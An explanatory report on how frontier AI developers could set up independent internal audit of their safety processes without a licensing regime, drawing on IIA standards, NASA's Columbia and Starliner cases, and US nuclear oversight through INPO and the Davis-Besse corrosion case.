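# Independent internal audit of frontier AI developers' safety processes without a licensing regime

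## Internal audit, and what the lack of a licence changes

Internal audit is a function inside an organisation that checks whether its risk management and controls work. It reports to the board of directors, not to the managers whose work it checks. The discipline dates from the 1930s, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). It is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

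Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model files from theft, and decide when a model is safe enough to release. All three companies have published a safety framework, which is a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides.

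The operator of a nuclear reactor makes decisions of this sort under a licensing regime, a law that forbids starting or continuing an activity without a public authority's permission. The authority can attach conditions to that permission and can withdraw it. As of October 2026, no US or EU law in force appears to require frontier developers to hold such a licence. Existing rules place duties on developers but do not require them to get an authority's permission to train or release a model.

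Without a licensing regime, the people who check a developer's safety work must get their standing from another source. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 has made this a practical problem. Line staff build, train, test or release an AI system and are responsible for its delivery. Verification staff, who may be employees or outsiders, check the line staff's safety work and are not responsible for delivery. How much they should be trusted depends on whether they understand the technology, whether they can trace a failure to its cause and confirm the repair, and what keeps them separate from line staff.

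### Who the auditors are, and who they are not

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets the profession's standards. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) apply whether a company's own employees, a hired firm or both do the auditing. The person in charge is called the chief audit executive or head of internal audit.

Boards want a head of internal audit because they have little first-hand knowledge of the company. Schuett (2024) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that directors from outside the company work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account, for instance by reporting that the method behind a risk estimate is flawed.

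Internal audit is different from testing a model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, might give a model a set of long tasks to learn what it can do unaided. An internal auditor would look at the company's process around such tests: who chose them, whether anyone left out an awkward one, who read the results, and what happened next. Schuett warns that much writing on AI uses "internal audit" loosely for any audit that insiders carry out, including tests of a model. The narrower corporate meaning matters here because only it includes the reporting line to the board.

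A compliance department also checks whether staff follow the rules, but it works for management. It writes procedures and trains staff, and an internal auditor may examine its work.

An outside assessor is a separate organisation that checks a developer's safety claims or processes. It is more independent of management than any employee can be, but it usually has less access to information. Developers already buy outside evaluations of particular model capabilities and security certificates such as ISO and SOC 2. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence, as of December 2025, that any of this work covered how a company governs itself or whether it follows its own safety framework.

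### The three lines

These roles are usually described using the IIA's Three Lines Model. The IIA issued a new version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page. Mims reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (2026) that the revision kept the core structure.

The first line is the managers and operational staff who are responsible for a risk and run the controls on it day to day. At an AI developer, this would include the engineer who tests a model on biological-weapons questions during training and must raise the alarm if the score passes a set level.

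Risk and compliance specialists form the second line. They advise, monitor and challenge the first line. They include the team that set the alarm level, which can also dispute the engineer's reading of a borderline score.

Internal audit is the third line. It gives the board assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement that a control or process works as claimed, and it makes no management decisions. In the same example, an auditor would find out whether the engineer's alarm reached the people who could delay a release, and whether the specialists' challenge changed anything. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents, because a pause is so costly that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

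Companies do not always keep the three lines separate. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it, so first-line staff do some second-line work. The IIA allows a head of internal audit to take on second-line duties, with safeguards. It also describes internal audit, the third line, as a leading practice that is not mandatory everywhere. Commitment 8 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes close to the idea of a third line. Under it, signatories give the board or an equivalent body responsibility for assurance about their management of systemic risk, but they choose who does the work.

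### What the Standards require

The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the internal audit function's ability to do its work without bias. Most of the provisions concern the board, which approves the function's plan, budget and charter, the document that sets out its authority, scope and reporting lines. The board also authorises the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit. It should meet the head without executives present, and work with executives to give auditors unrestricted access to data, records, staff and premises. At least once a year, the head must confirm to the board that the function is still independent and report any incident that may have compromised its independence.

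Other rules apply to the individual auditor. The IIA presumes that auditors lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. This rule is awkward for AI because, according to Gomez and colleagues, specialists who can audit a model are scarce and major model releases come roughly 110 days apart. An engineer who moves from the evaluation team to internal audit could not audit evaluations, the subject she knows best, for about three releases. The IIA also warns against pay that depends on the revenue growth of the activity under review, and notes that an auditor's investments may create a conflict of interest. For example, an auditor who holds shares in the developer could profit from a launch that her report might delay.

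Auditors may only take on work for which they have or can acquire the necessary skills, and the audit function as a whole must have or obtain the skills for the work it has committed to in its charter. A head of internal audit who lacks machine-learning specialists can hire them from outside, which is known as co-sourcing when the head keeps control of the work.

Auditors must work with management to identify root causes, but only "when possible". The accompanying guidance describes a root cause first as a direct reason for the problem and then as an underlying or deeper issue, so an auditor could stop at the direct reason and still claim to have followed the text.

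The wording on follow-up is firmer. Auditors must confirm that management has carried out the agreed actions by asking about progress, making follow-up assessments according to risk, and keeping a tracking system up to date. If an action is late, they must get an explanation and record it. The head of internal audit then judges whether executives have accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates by delaying, and takes an unresolved case to the board. However, auditors need not assess every completed action, so they can close a finding they rank low just because management says it has been fixed.

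All this depends heavily on the board's goodwill. Access, budget and the private meetings fall under what the IIA calls essential conditions, which the board and executives are supposed to meet. If they refuse, the head of internal audit must explain the consequences and may conclude that the function cannot conform to the Standards. The head should then document the reasons, share them with the board and executives, and make them available to the outside reviewer who assesses the audit function's quality. The procedure does not include informing a government or the public.

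### Position, money and judgement

Engineers who check safety-critical software distinguish kinds of independence more finely. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* (IV&V stands for independent verification and validation) uses three categories from IEEE, an engineering standards body: managerial, financial and technical independence. These concern position, money and judgement respectively.

Independence of position depends on who decides what the checkers examine and who receives their report. Independence of money depends on who sets their budget and pay, and who can cut either. Checkers have independence of technical judgement when they use their own expertise to assess the system instead of just repeating the builders' explanation.

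An auditor can easily have one of these without the others. An internal auditor may report to the board and have a budget the board approved, yet be unable to read the code of a capability test and so have to take the evaluation team's word for what it measures. Outside researchers may understand the test better than its designers do and still depend on the developer for next year's contract. A National Academies report on software checking observes that tight deadlines and budgets can also push managers to cut independent checks in the circumstances that call for more of them.

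The IIA's rules protect auditors' independence mostly through their position in the company. They give some financial independence, since the board approves the audit budget, although the money still belongs to the company under audit. For technical judgement, the rules require competence, but they also direct auditors to management for help with root causes because managers "may be in a better position to understand" them. Relying on managers in this way is sensible when the subject is late invoices, but riskier when only a dozen people understand the system and all of them work on it.

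### One finding from start to end

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires tests for dangerous capabilities on the exact version of a model that goes to customers. An auditor compares the test records of ten releases with the models that shipped and finds that, for two of them, the tests ran on an earlier version.

In the IIA's terms, the criterion is to test what you ship, and the condition is that two releases went out without anyone testing their final form. A significant gap between the two is a finding.

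The auditor then asks why. The engineer on duty started the tests before the final version was ready, because the tests take five days and that version arrived two days before launch. Starting early was the proximate cause, the event that directly led to the failure. A company that stopped here would remind engineers to test the right version, but the next engineer with two days to run five days of tests would do the same thing.

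A root cause is a condition that, if removed, would have prevented the failure and others like it. Here the launch team set the date before anyone had scheduled the tests, and the release software let models through without checking for a matching test record. An auditor has to read the planning messages and the software's settings to see this, because an interview with the engineer would not reveal it, and has to know enough to notice that the check is missing.

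The missing tests must be run on the two released models, but that fixes only the immediate problem. A corrective action is a change meant to remove the root cause. For example, management might agree to block any release whose test record does not match the model, and to let only someone outside the launch team override the block. The audit report must name who is responsible for this change and give a deadline.

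On that date the responsible manager reports that the block is in place. Fix confirmation means that someone other than the person who made the fix checks that it exists and works. The auditor tries to push a mismatched model through a copy of the release system to see whether the block stops it. After the next few real releases, she reads the log of overrides. If the block works but launch managers obtained an override every time, the fix is in place but the root cause remains.

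The head of internal audit closes the finding after accepting this evidence. With many tracking systems, a busy auditor would be tempted to close it when the manager reported that the work was done, which in this case would have been too early.

### What a licence supplies, and what might stand in for it

A licence can help even verification staff who never meet the regulator, first by securing their access. An authority can make inspection a condition of the licence, so a manager who withholds a log file from a checker puts the whole operation at risk. Without a licence, employees can get access through a charter approved by the board, and outsiders through a contract. Either document can grant broad access, but the board can amend the charter, and an outside assessor whose client withholds a log must choose between suing the client, resigning and writing a weaker report. A clause requiring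 the developer to disclose every refusal of access would probably help the assessor more than a broad promise to cooperate.

A licence also lets verification staff who are overruled inside the company take the matter to an authority with legal power to act. Internal auditors can normally go no higher than the board. The IIA does require them to report violations of law to those with authority to deal with them, but a developer that departs from a voluntary safety framework may have broken no law. An assessor with a contractual right to publish, which the developer cannot veto, can fill part of this gap by informing customers, investors and legislators at once. But few of those readers can compel the developer to do anything, and some findings, such as a working method for stealing a model, cannot be published safely. If the developer chooses what to redact, readers cannot tell whether it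 withheld a finding for security reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

The hardest part of a licensing regime to replace is the threat of suspension. A licensing authority can suspend an activity before anyone is harmed, while an internal auditor can only take the matter to the board, which may or may not order a halt.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can influence executives before any harm occurs. An unfixed finding in the audit file would be valuable evidence for a claimant, which gives executives a reason to fix the problem but also a reason to prefer that nobody records it. Liability is a weaker deterrent once the possible damage exceeds the value of everything the company owns.

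An insurer can act earlier by tying cover or its price to regular audits and confirmed fixes. This can stop a developer only if it cannot do business uninsured, for example because a lender or a large customer insists on cover. Customers can also reserve a contractual right to suspend purchases while a serious finding is unresolved.

Customers and claimants put pressure on developers mainly over products already in use. When a model is still in training, or only the developer's own staff use it, the developer has no customers to lose over it, and often there is no injured party who could sue. Gomez and colleagues observe that current external assurance also largely does not cover such internal use, so auditing it depends mostly on the board's charter.

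## NASA: independent checking with no outside licensor

NASA decides whether its own crewed missions are safe enough to launch, and no outside authority licenses those flights. It can choose to keep the people who check a spacecraft separate from the people who have to launch it on time, and it can reverse that choice in the next budget. A frontier AI developer is in much the same position, although NASA also answers to Congress and faces a public investigation when a crew dies.

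### Checking the software

NASA founded its Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) programme in 1993 and traces it to recommendations from the National Research Council and the presidential commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. According to NASA's *Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility*, the programme has more than 275 people in Fairmont, West Virginia.

Verification checks that software meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it will do what the mission needs. The engineers look for bugs that could end a mission. Since the mid-2010s they have also looked for security weaknesses in ground systems, according to Dark Reading's *NASA focuses on cybersecurity of its mission critical software*. They try to find these problems while the software is still in development. Greg Blaney, who worked in the programme, told a NASA podcast that catching errors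 early saves projects money and time.

The agency pays for this work, so the engineers have some financial independence from the project they are checking. But it cannot fund the work for every project that needs it. Each year the Office of the Chief Engineer picks the projects whose software is most likely to fail and would do the most damage if it did. NASA's inspector general found in *NASA’s Independent Verification and Validation Program* that the office had picked 17 projects for fiscal year 2014 and that NASA could fund only 13. The other four had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it.

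A mission can therefore go ahead without the check. In NASA's *Mission and Software Safety*, the Goddard Space Flight Center, which houses the verification office, calls the office a "resource" for its "mission partners". This sounds more like a service than a required approval, and the engineers' influence probably depends on whether project managers want to fix the problems the engineers find.

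An agency-level budget protects the engineers from a project manager who dislikes their findings, but not from cuts to the agency. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting the facility's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million, as Beard reported in The Dominion Post.

### How NASA came to accept foam strikes

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an outside panel, published its *Report Volume I* (2003) that August.

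The shuttle's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris, because parts of the heat shield were so soft that a thumbnail would mark them. Yet Columbia came back from its first flight in 1981 needing more than 300 new heat shield tiles. According to the Board's report, foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 missions that had imagery. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near the point where the tank joins the orbiter. The ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to tell, including Columbia's last.

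Once NASA managers logged such an event as an "in-flight anomaly", someone had to resolve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. After the first known loss from the ramp, in 1983, managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles. The paperwork did not mention any correction to the foam. After the second loss, in 1990, engineers made vent holes in the foam because they thought trapped gas was forcing it off, but the Board's own experiments later pointed to other possible mechanisms. In 1992 one office closed an event by calling the damage an accepted risk, while another closed the same event by holding that foam loss was not a safety issue.

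Although these findings had all been closed, the foam kept coming off. In October 2002 a chunk about 12 inches long struck the shuttle Atlantis near the base of a booster. Managers set the deadline for corrective action after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the mission management team looked up the argument for continuing to fly and called it "lousy" in an email.

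The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who largely wrote the Board's eighth chapter, calls this process the "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains that the term describes how people gradually redefine an anomaly as normal. NASA's managers took each safe landing as evidence that foam was a maintenance problem, and each decision to fly looked reasonable on its own.

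### Why the safety staff did not object

The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money. The Challenger commission had recommended a safety office that was independent of NASA's programmes and had direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office in 1986, but programmes and field centres still funded safety work. Congress's auditors criticised this in 1990, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problem in 2003. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from the centres, and so paid the specialists who were supposed to oversee it. At Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the centre, the programme and headquarters. In the safety review before each launch, he had to assess his own activities.

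Besides the funding problem, the safety staff lacked the means to do their own analysis. In a meeting they could only approve the engineers' work or argue with people who had more information. During Columbia's flight, engineers estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. Boeing had recently moved this work to Houston, and the engineers using the model had no guidance from their more experienced colleagues in California. No safety specialist stepped in. A safety office with its own budget would also have missed these problems unless it employed someone who understood Crater.

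Engineers and managers requested images of the wing in orbit three times but got none. Michael Card, a manager in the headquarters safety office, discussed the idea with two safety colleagues on the seventh day. On the fourteenth he took it to the head of space flight, who agreed only to images that would not interfere with other work, and nobody took any. Card's position outside the programme let him raise the question but not order a photograph. Meanwhile, a safety contractor's engineer agreed with the damage analysis, according to the contractor's log.

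The Board thought managers had reversed the burden of proof. The engineers had to show that Columbia was in danger before they could get the images they needed to show it.

### Two sets of causes

The Board argued that many accident investigations identify only the part that broke and the person closest to the failure. Organisations then repair the part, replace or retrain the person, and believe they have solved the problem. The Board named the foam strike as the physical cause and listed the organisational causes separately. These included schedule pressure, years of tight budgets, reliance on past success instead of testing, and barriers that kept safety information from the people who needed it.

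It made 29 recommendations, and NASA had to carry out 15 of them before flying again, as Warwick reported for Flightglobal. Most of those 15 dealt with the physical cause, according to the executive summary that Spaceflight Now reproduced. NASA could therefore return to flight before finishing the organisational changes.

The Board's main organisational recommendation was an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would own the technical standards and alone could grant waivers from them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over everyone working on shuttle safety.

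The programme had issued waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 shuttle hazards that NASA tracked in a category where failure would mean losing the vehicle and crew. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick.

A technical authority of this kind has more power than an internal auditor because it can refuse a waiver, whereas an auditor can only report that managers are granting too many.

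### What NASA built and then changed

NASA set up an engineering and safety centre that could run its own analyses. It also made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. Senior specialists called warrant holders made decisions about particular systems on his behalf. Before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before flight, according to BTW Media. Discovery's tank then shed a large piece of foam from a different area, and NASA grounded the shuttles again for another redesign.

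NASA soon replaced the warrant system with one in which the administrator delegates authority over engineering, safety and crew health, partly through the field centres, to specialists assigned to each programme. The programme does not fund these specialists, and they can raise disagreements through their own chain of command. The change brought this authority closer to the working engineers, but it also placed much of it in centres that rely on the programmes for work, so some of the dependence the Board criticised may have returned.

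In its fiscal 2026 budget request, NASA also proposed shrinking and restructuring both the engineering and safety centre and the software verification programme, as part of consolidating technical authority across the agency.

### Starliner

The most recent test of NASA's safety arrangements involved Starliner, a capsule Boeing developed under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had to decide whether to accept it for a crew. In June 2024, five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station with two astronauts aboard. Four of the thrusters recovered, and the crew docked. The astronauts spent 286 days in orbit and returned in a SpaceX capsule, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026).

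In February 2026 NASA released an independent investigation and put the flight in its most serious class of mishap. *We failed them*, in The Space Review, describes the three root causes the investigators named. NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme had left it with too little knowledge of the spacecraft. Boeing's weak systems engineering had let thrusters operate outside their qualified range. NASA's programme staff wanted two successful providers so much that they accepted more risk.

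Thrusters had also failed on Starliner's two uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said that the inquiries into those flights often stopped before finding even the proximate cause. Staff applied a fix anyway or accepted the fault as unexplained, much as their predecessors had done with foam. NASA says that after the 2019 flight, Boeing planned changes to its engineering board's authority, its testing and its review of problems, and that NASA drew up actions of its own. These plans could address only the causes that had already been found.

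The question of who declares an anomaly arose again when Starliner's thrusters failed. NASA did not class the failures as a mishap or a close call while the crew was in orbit. Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's outside safety panel, argued that classing them promptly would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. Wattles (2026) reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* that NASA then let the commercial crew programme investigate itself, a decision Isaacman called "inconsistent with NASA safety culture".

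Some staff told the investigators that managers dismissed views that did not fit the outcome they wanted. Scientific American reported that staff outside Boeing and the crew programme felt particularly excluded. Some also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Board had criticised the same reversal in 2003.

Even so, NASA decided in 2024 not to bring the crew home in Starliner. Another thruster failed during the empty capsule's descent, leaving no backup for control in one direction. In 2003, engineers who suspected damage to Columbia could not get images of it. It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the technical authorities, because managers in 2024 also had a SpaceX capsule that could bring the crew home.

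In July 2026, NASA's inspector general blamed Starliner's problems on overconfidence, unrealistic schedules and NASA's poor knowledge of the vehicle, according to Lenta.ru's *Отчет о Starliner указал на проблемы Boeing* (2026), which relayed a SpaceNews report. Starliner will not carry astronauts until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

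### Did separation make the checking better?

NASA flew the shuttle until 2011 without losing another crew. That is weak evidence that the new reporting lines helped, since NASA also redesigned the foam and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

The Board found better evidence outside NASA, at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre that independently verifies that the US Air Force's rockets are ready for launch. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches under this arrangement, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. But the figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and the two groups of launches may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

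The US Navy's submarine programmes also keep technical authority and funding away from programme managers, and its nuclear ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. But this separation was only one of the Navy's safety practices. It also trained staff relentlessly on past accidents, including Challenger, and its reactor chiefs pressed people for dissenting opinions. The engineers who owned the technical requirements were responsible for safety, rather than a detached office.

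Separated staff can lose touch with the work, and the Board found this had already happened at NASA. The agency's system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence to affect designs. In the 1990s NASA also handed much of its shuttle work to a contractor, cut mandatory inspection points by more than half, and relied more on reviews and metrics. Many experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over. NASA was then further removed from the contractor's daily work and less able to judge it. Universe Today's *Report Blames NASA and Boeing for Botched Starliner Flight Test* reports Isaacman as saying that, similarly, a "limited-touch" approach to Starliner left NASA without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently.

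Independent review did not guarantee a sound conclusion either. Congress created NASA's outside safety panel in 1967, after three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad. In 1996 the panel reviewed the new shuttle contract and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that cost-cutting was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk.

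Separate funding seems to remove one reason for silence, but it does not give checkers the knowledge to object. The Navy's reactor programme regularly moves key headquarters staff into field jobs so that they stay familiar with operations and maintenance. This would be harder for an internal audit function to copy, because under the IIA's 12-month rule an auditor who had just returned from such a job could not audit the work she knew best.

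## US nuclear power: industry inspection alongside a licence

A US nuclear plant cannot run without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactor safety. The NRC inspects each plant and requires it to have its own quality staff. Since 1979, the industry has also paid for a separate body of inspectors.

### The plant's own quality staff

The rules on quality staff are in Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations. They date from 1970 and were last amended in March 2026, according to CustomsMobile's reproduction of the text, *Appendix B to Part 50*. A company must describe its quality programme when it applies for a licence, and the rules still apply once the plant is running.

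Under Appendix B, quality staff must have the authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that someone has carried them out. They must report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". They need not report to the board, so their position is weaker than that of an internal auditor under the IIA's Standards. But a plant can give them a power that internal auditors lack by setting hold points, where work must stop until its designated inspector agrees that it may continue.

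Nobody may inspect their own work, and auditors must not have direct responsibilities in the area they audit. There is no equivalent of the IIA's 12-month rule, so an engineer who moved from maintenance to quality could apparently audit maintenance straight away.

The plant must promptly identify and correct faults. If a fault is significant, the plant must also determine the cause, act to prevent a repeat, and report the cause and the action to management. This is stricter than the IIA's instruction to look for root causes "when possible". However, the duty to find the cause applies only if someone judges the fault significant, and the plant's own staff make that judgement first.

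Some plants had major quality failures during construction despite these rules. An NRC study for Congress traced the failures to utility managers who were unwilling or unable to control their projects properly.

### Inspectors from other plants

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and enforce its own standards alongside stricter government rules. That December the utilities founded the non-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

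*Changing Business as Usual*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, gives the fullest description of INPO's methods. The commission investigated the 2010 spill and considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. It reported that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.

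The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined how the plant corrected its own faults. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

These inspectors are technically credible because many of them run reactors themselves. INPO also matches industry salaries, which a government agency usually cannot do. In January 2026 it had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

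The inspectors' independence is more limited. INPO has described its board as 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. The utilities fund it in proportion to the number of reactors they own. An advisory council drawn mainly from outside the industry reviews INPO's activities, but it can only advise. A single utility would struggle to soften an inspection, because its competitors and neighbours also sit on the board, but the utilities together control the inspectors' budget. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

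### Why utilities act on the findings

At an annual conference, INPO's president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and shows them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. A chief executive whose site gets a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s as of the oil spill commission's report. At the conference dinner, INPO names only the sites with the top grade.

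The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, covers damage to the plants themselves. It can view the grades at INPO's office and charges sites with the best grades less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight. No utility had ever left, and the oil spill commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss withdrawing cover if one did.

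The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. In his account, utilities had operated independently before Three Mile Island, then began to cooperate because a badly run plant anywhere threatened them all. Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, adds that federal liability law had made the utilities insurers of each other, so each had a financial interest in the others' safety.

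But INPO also relied on the regulator, and needed the NRC to close Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report serious safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response and sent letters and more inspectors, and its concerns then prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. The company needed a recovery plan before it could restart the plant, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the one it submitted. Several top executives lost their jobs, and the industry took the case as proof of INPO's influence.

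INPO does not publish its grades, but it tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. The NRC has sometimes relied on INPO. According to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the industry resisted government inspection of how it managed its plants, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO-led initiatives. The campaign group POGO complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the NRC had largely left the industry to regulate itself.

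The oil spill commission credited INPO with part of the fall in emergency reactor shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure since the 1980s. INPO's share is hard to determine because the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid bolted onto the reactor. The nozzle tipped over as they withdrew their equipment, and in the metal around it they found a cavity that went through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding in the pressurised cooling water, which it was not designed to do. GAO, the audit office of Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island (GAO 2004).

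The cooling water, which contained boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a crack in the nozzle and corroded the lid. An NRC task force reported in October 2002 that such leaks could corrode steel at about four inches a year even when they were too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly.

The plant's staff had seen signs of the problem for years. In 1996 they recorded mounds of boric acid on the lid, but nobody cleaned the lid, and they closed the report almost three years later. In 1998 they found fist-sized lumps, and in 2000 deposits that had flowed through openings around the lid. Rust was also clogging the filters of a radiation monitor, until staff had to replace them every day or two instead of every month. Engineers attributed the acid to leaks elsewhere and the rust to corrosion in other equipment.

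The plant's owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), later reviewed 22 of these reports. FENOC's investigators found in *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) that staff had documented the faults adequately but rated them too low to require a root cause analysis, so the rule that a plant must find the cause of a significant fault was little help. The investigators also saw little evidence that the quality staff had been involved.

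A check on earlier fixes did not help either. After two nuts went missing from a leaking valve in 1998, the plant analysed the causes of the valve's problems three times. In October 2000 a review concluded that the corrective actions from the second analysis had been effective, but the work that followed these boric acid problems had not led anyone to discover the corrosion of the lid.

### What the outside inspectors missed

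The NRC's senior inspector at the plant learned of the deposits on the lid in spring 2000. He did not tell his supervisor or investigate further. His regional office was concentrating on other plants that seemed to have more serious problems.

In 1993, groups of plant owners argued that routine inspections would reveal acid damage well before it became dangerous. The NRC accepted this argument without independently verifying several of its assumptions.

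In 2001, after a more dangerous type of crack was found at another plant, the NRC recommended that the plants most at risk inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FENOC wanted to wait until its next refuelling stop in the spring. NRC staff prepared an order to shut the reactor down, but the agency let it run until 16 February 2002 with extra precautions. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, argues that the agency overruled its own staff's safety concerns. Even so, the inspection the NRC had demanded led to the repair that exposed the cavity.

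INPO's regular evaluations had not revealed the corrosion either. INPO keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge how close its inspectors came to finding it.

### From a missed inspection to its causes

On 13 March 2002 the NRC sent FENOC a letter requiring it, among other things, to get the agency's approval before restarting the plant, as the NRC (2002) later noted. The company's first analysis, *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (FENOC, 2002), was mainly technical and concluded that inadequate inspection of the lid had let the leak continue.

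A second team, led by an engineer from another FENOC plant and including outside consultants, investigated why staff had not recognised the danger. The team drew on more than 120 interviews and about 700 documents. It found that managers had focused on production since the mid-1990s and had thought that doing the minimum to satisfy the regulator was safe enough. Staff assumed that a problem was not serious until someone proved it was, much as NASA's managers did during Columbia's last flight. Bonuses for senior staff rewarded production more than safety.

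FENOC and the NRC task force disagreed over whether the plant's procedures had been good enough. FENOC's team thought that its programmes would have prevented the serious damage if staff had followed them. The task force warned that even a properly run programme for controlling boric acid might not reveal a leak in time. If the task force was right, plants needed better ways to find leaks as well as better discipline.

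INPO warned utilities in a confidential report of its own that putting production ahead of safety could be a wider problem in the industry. The public learned of the report because someone leaked it to the New York Times, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

The NRC then checked FENOC's work in three stages. Its inspectors examined whether the company had found the root causes, whether it had chosen and carried out suitable corrective actions, and whether those actions worked. One NRC inspection report (2004) noted that the plant's quality staff had by then identified problems similar to those the inspectors found, but managers had not resolved them promptly or effectively. The inspectors also said that many of the corrective actions were too recent to judge their results.

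### What an unlicensed industry could copy

A company's board could adopt most of Appendix B without being required to by law. It could free quality staff from cost and schedule pressure, set hold points before risky steps, and require staff to find the root cause of every significant fault. Judging by Davis-Besse, someone outside the line staff should also decide which faults are significant.

The industry also created INPO without legislation. Other industries could use visiting teams and private rankings, but they might find it harder to share information. When the oil spill commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling, it noted that oil companies might not want to reveal proprietary technology to competitors and would need assurances about antitrust claims. Nuclear plants, by contrast, used a small number of known designs. AI developers would probably share the oil companies' worries,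 since an engineer on loan from a rival could learn how to build a better model. A common body could employ permanent inspectors, but it would have less of the up-to-date expertise that INPO gets from people on loan.

Insurance pressure would be harder to reproduce. US nuclear utilities share a mutual insurer and expect an accident at one to hurt them all. An AI developer might gain customers when a rival's model fails, unless the failure damaged trust in the whole industry or led to strict new laws.

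Experience elsewhere gives mixed evidence on whether such pressure works without a regulator. The oil spill commission cited research finding that executives in Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme in the chemical industry, persuaded other companies to follow its code, though this is evidence about compliance rather than accidents. The commission also described a voluntary US programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed". Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, wanted any oil industry equivalent of INPO to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority".

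The NRC's power to keep a plant closed did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and the agency hesitated to use it in 2001. But once the corrosion was found, FENOC had to do more than replace the lid and promise better inspections before it could restart the reactor. An AI developer could promise to suspend work until an outside assessor had confirmed a fix, but without a licence or an enforceable contract it could change its mind.

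## Published designs for auditing AI developers

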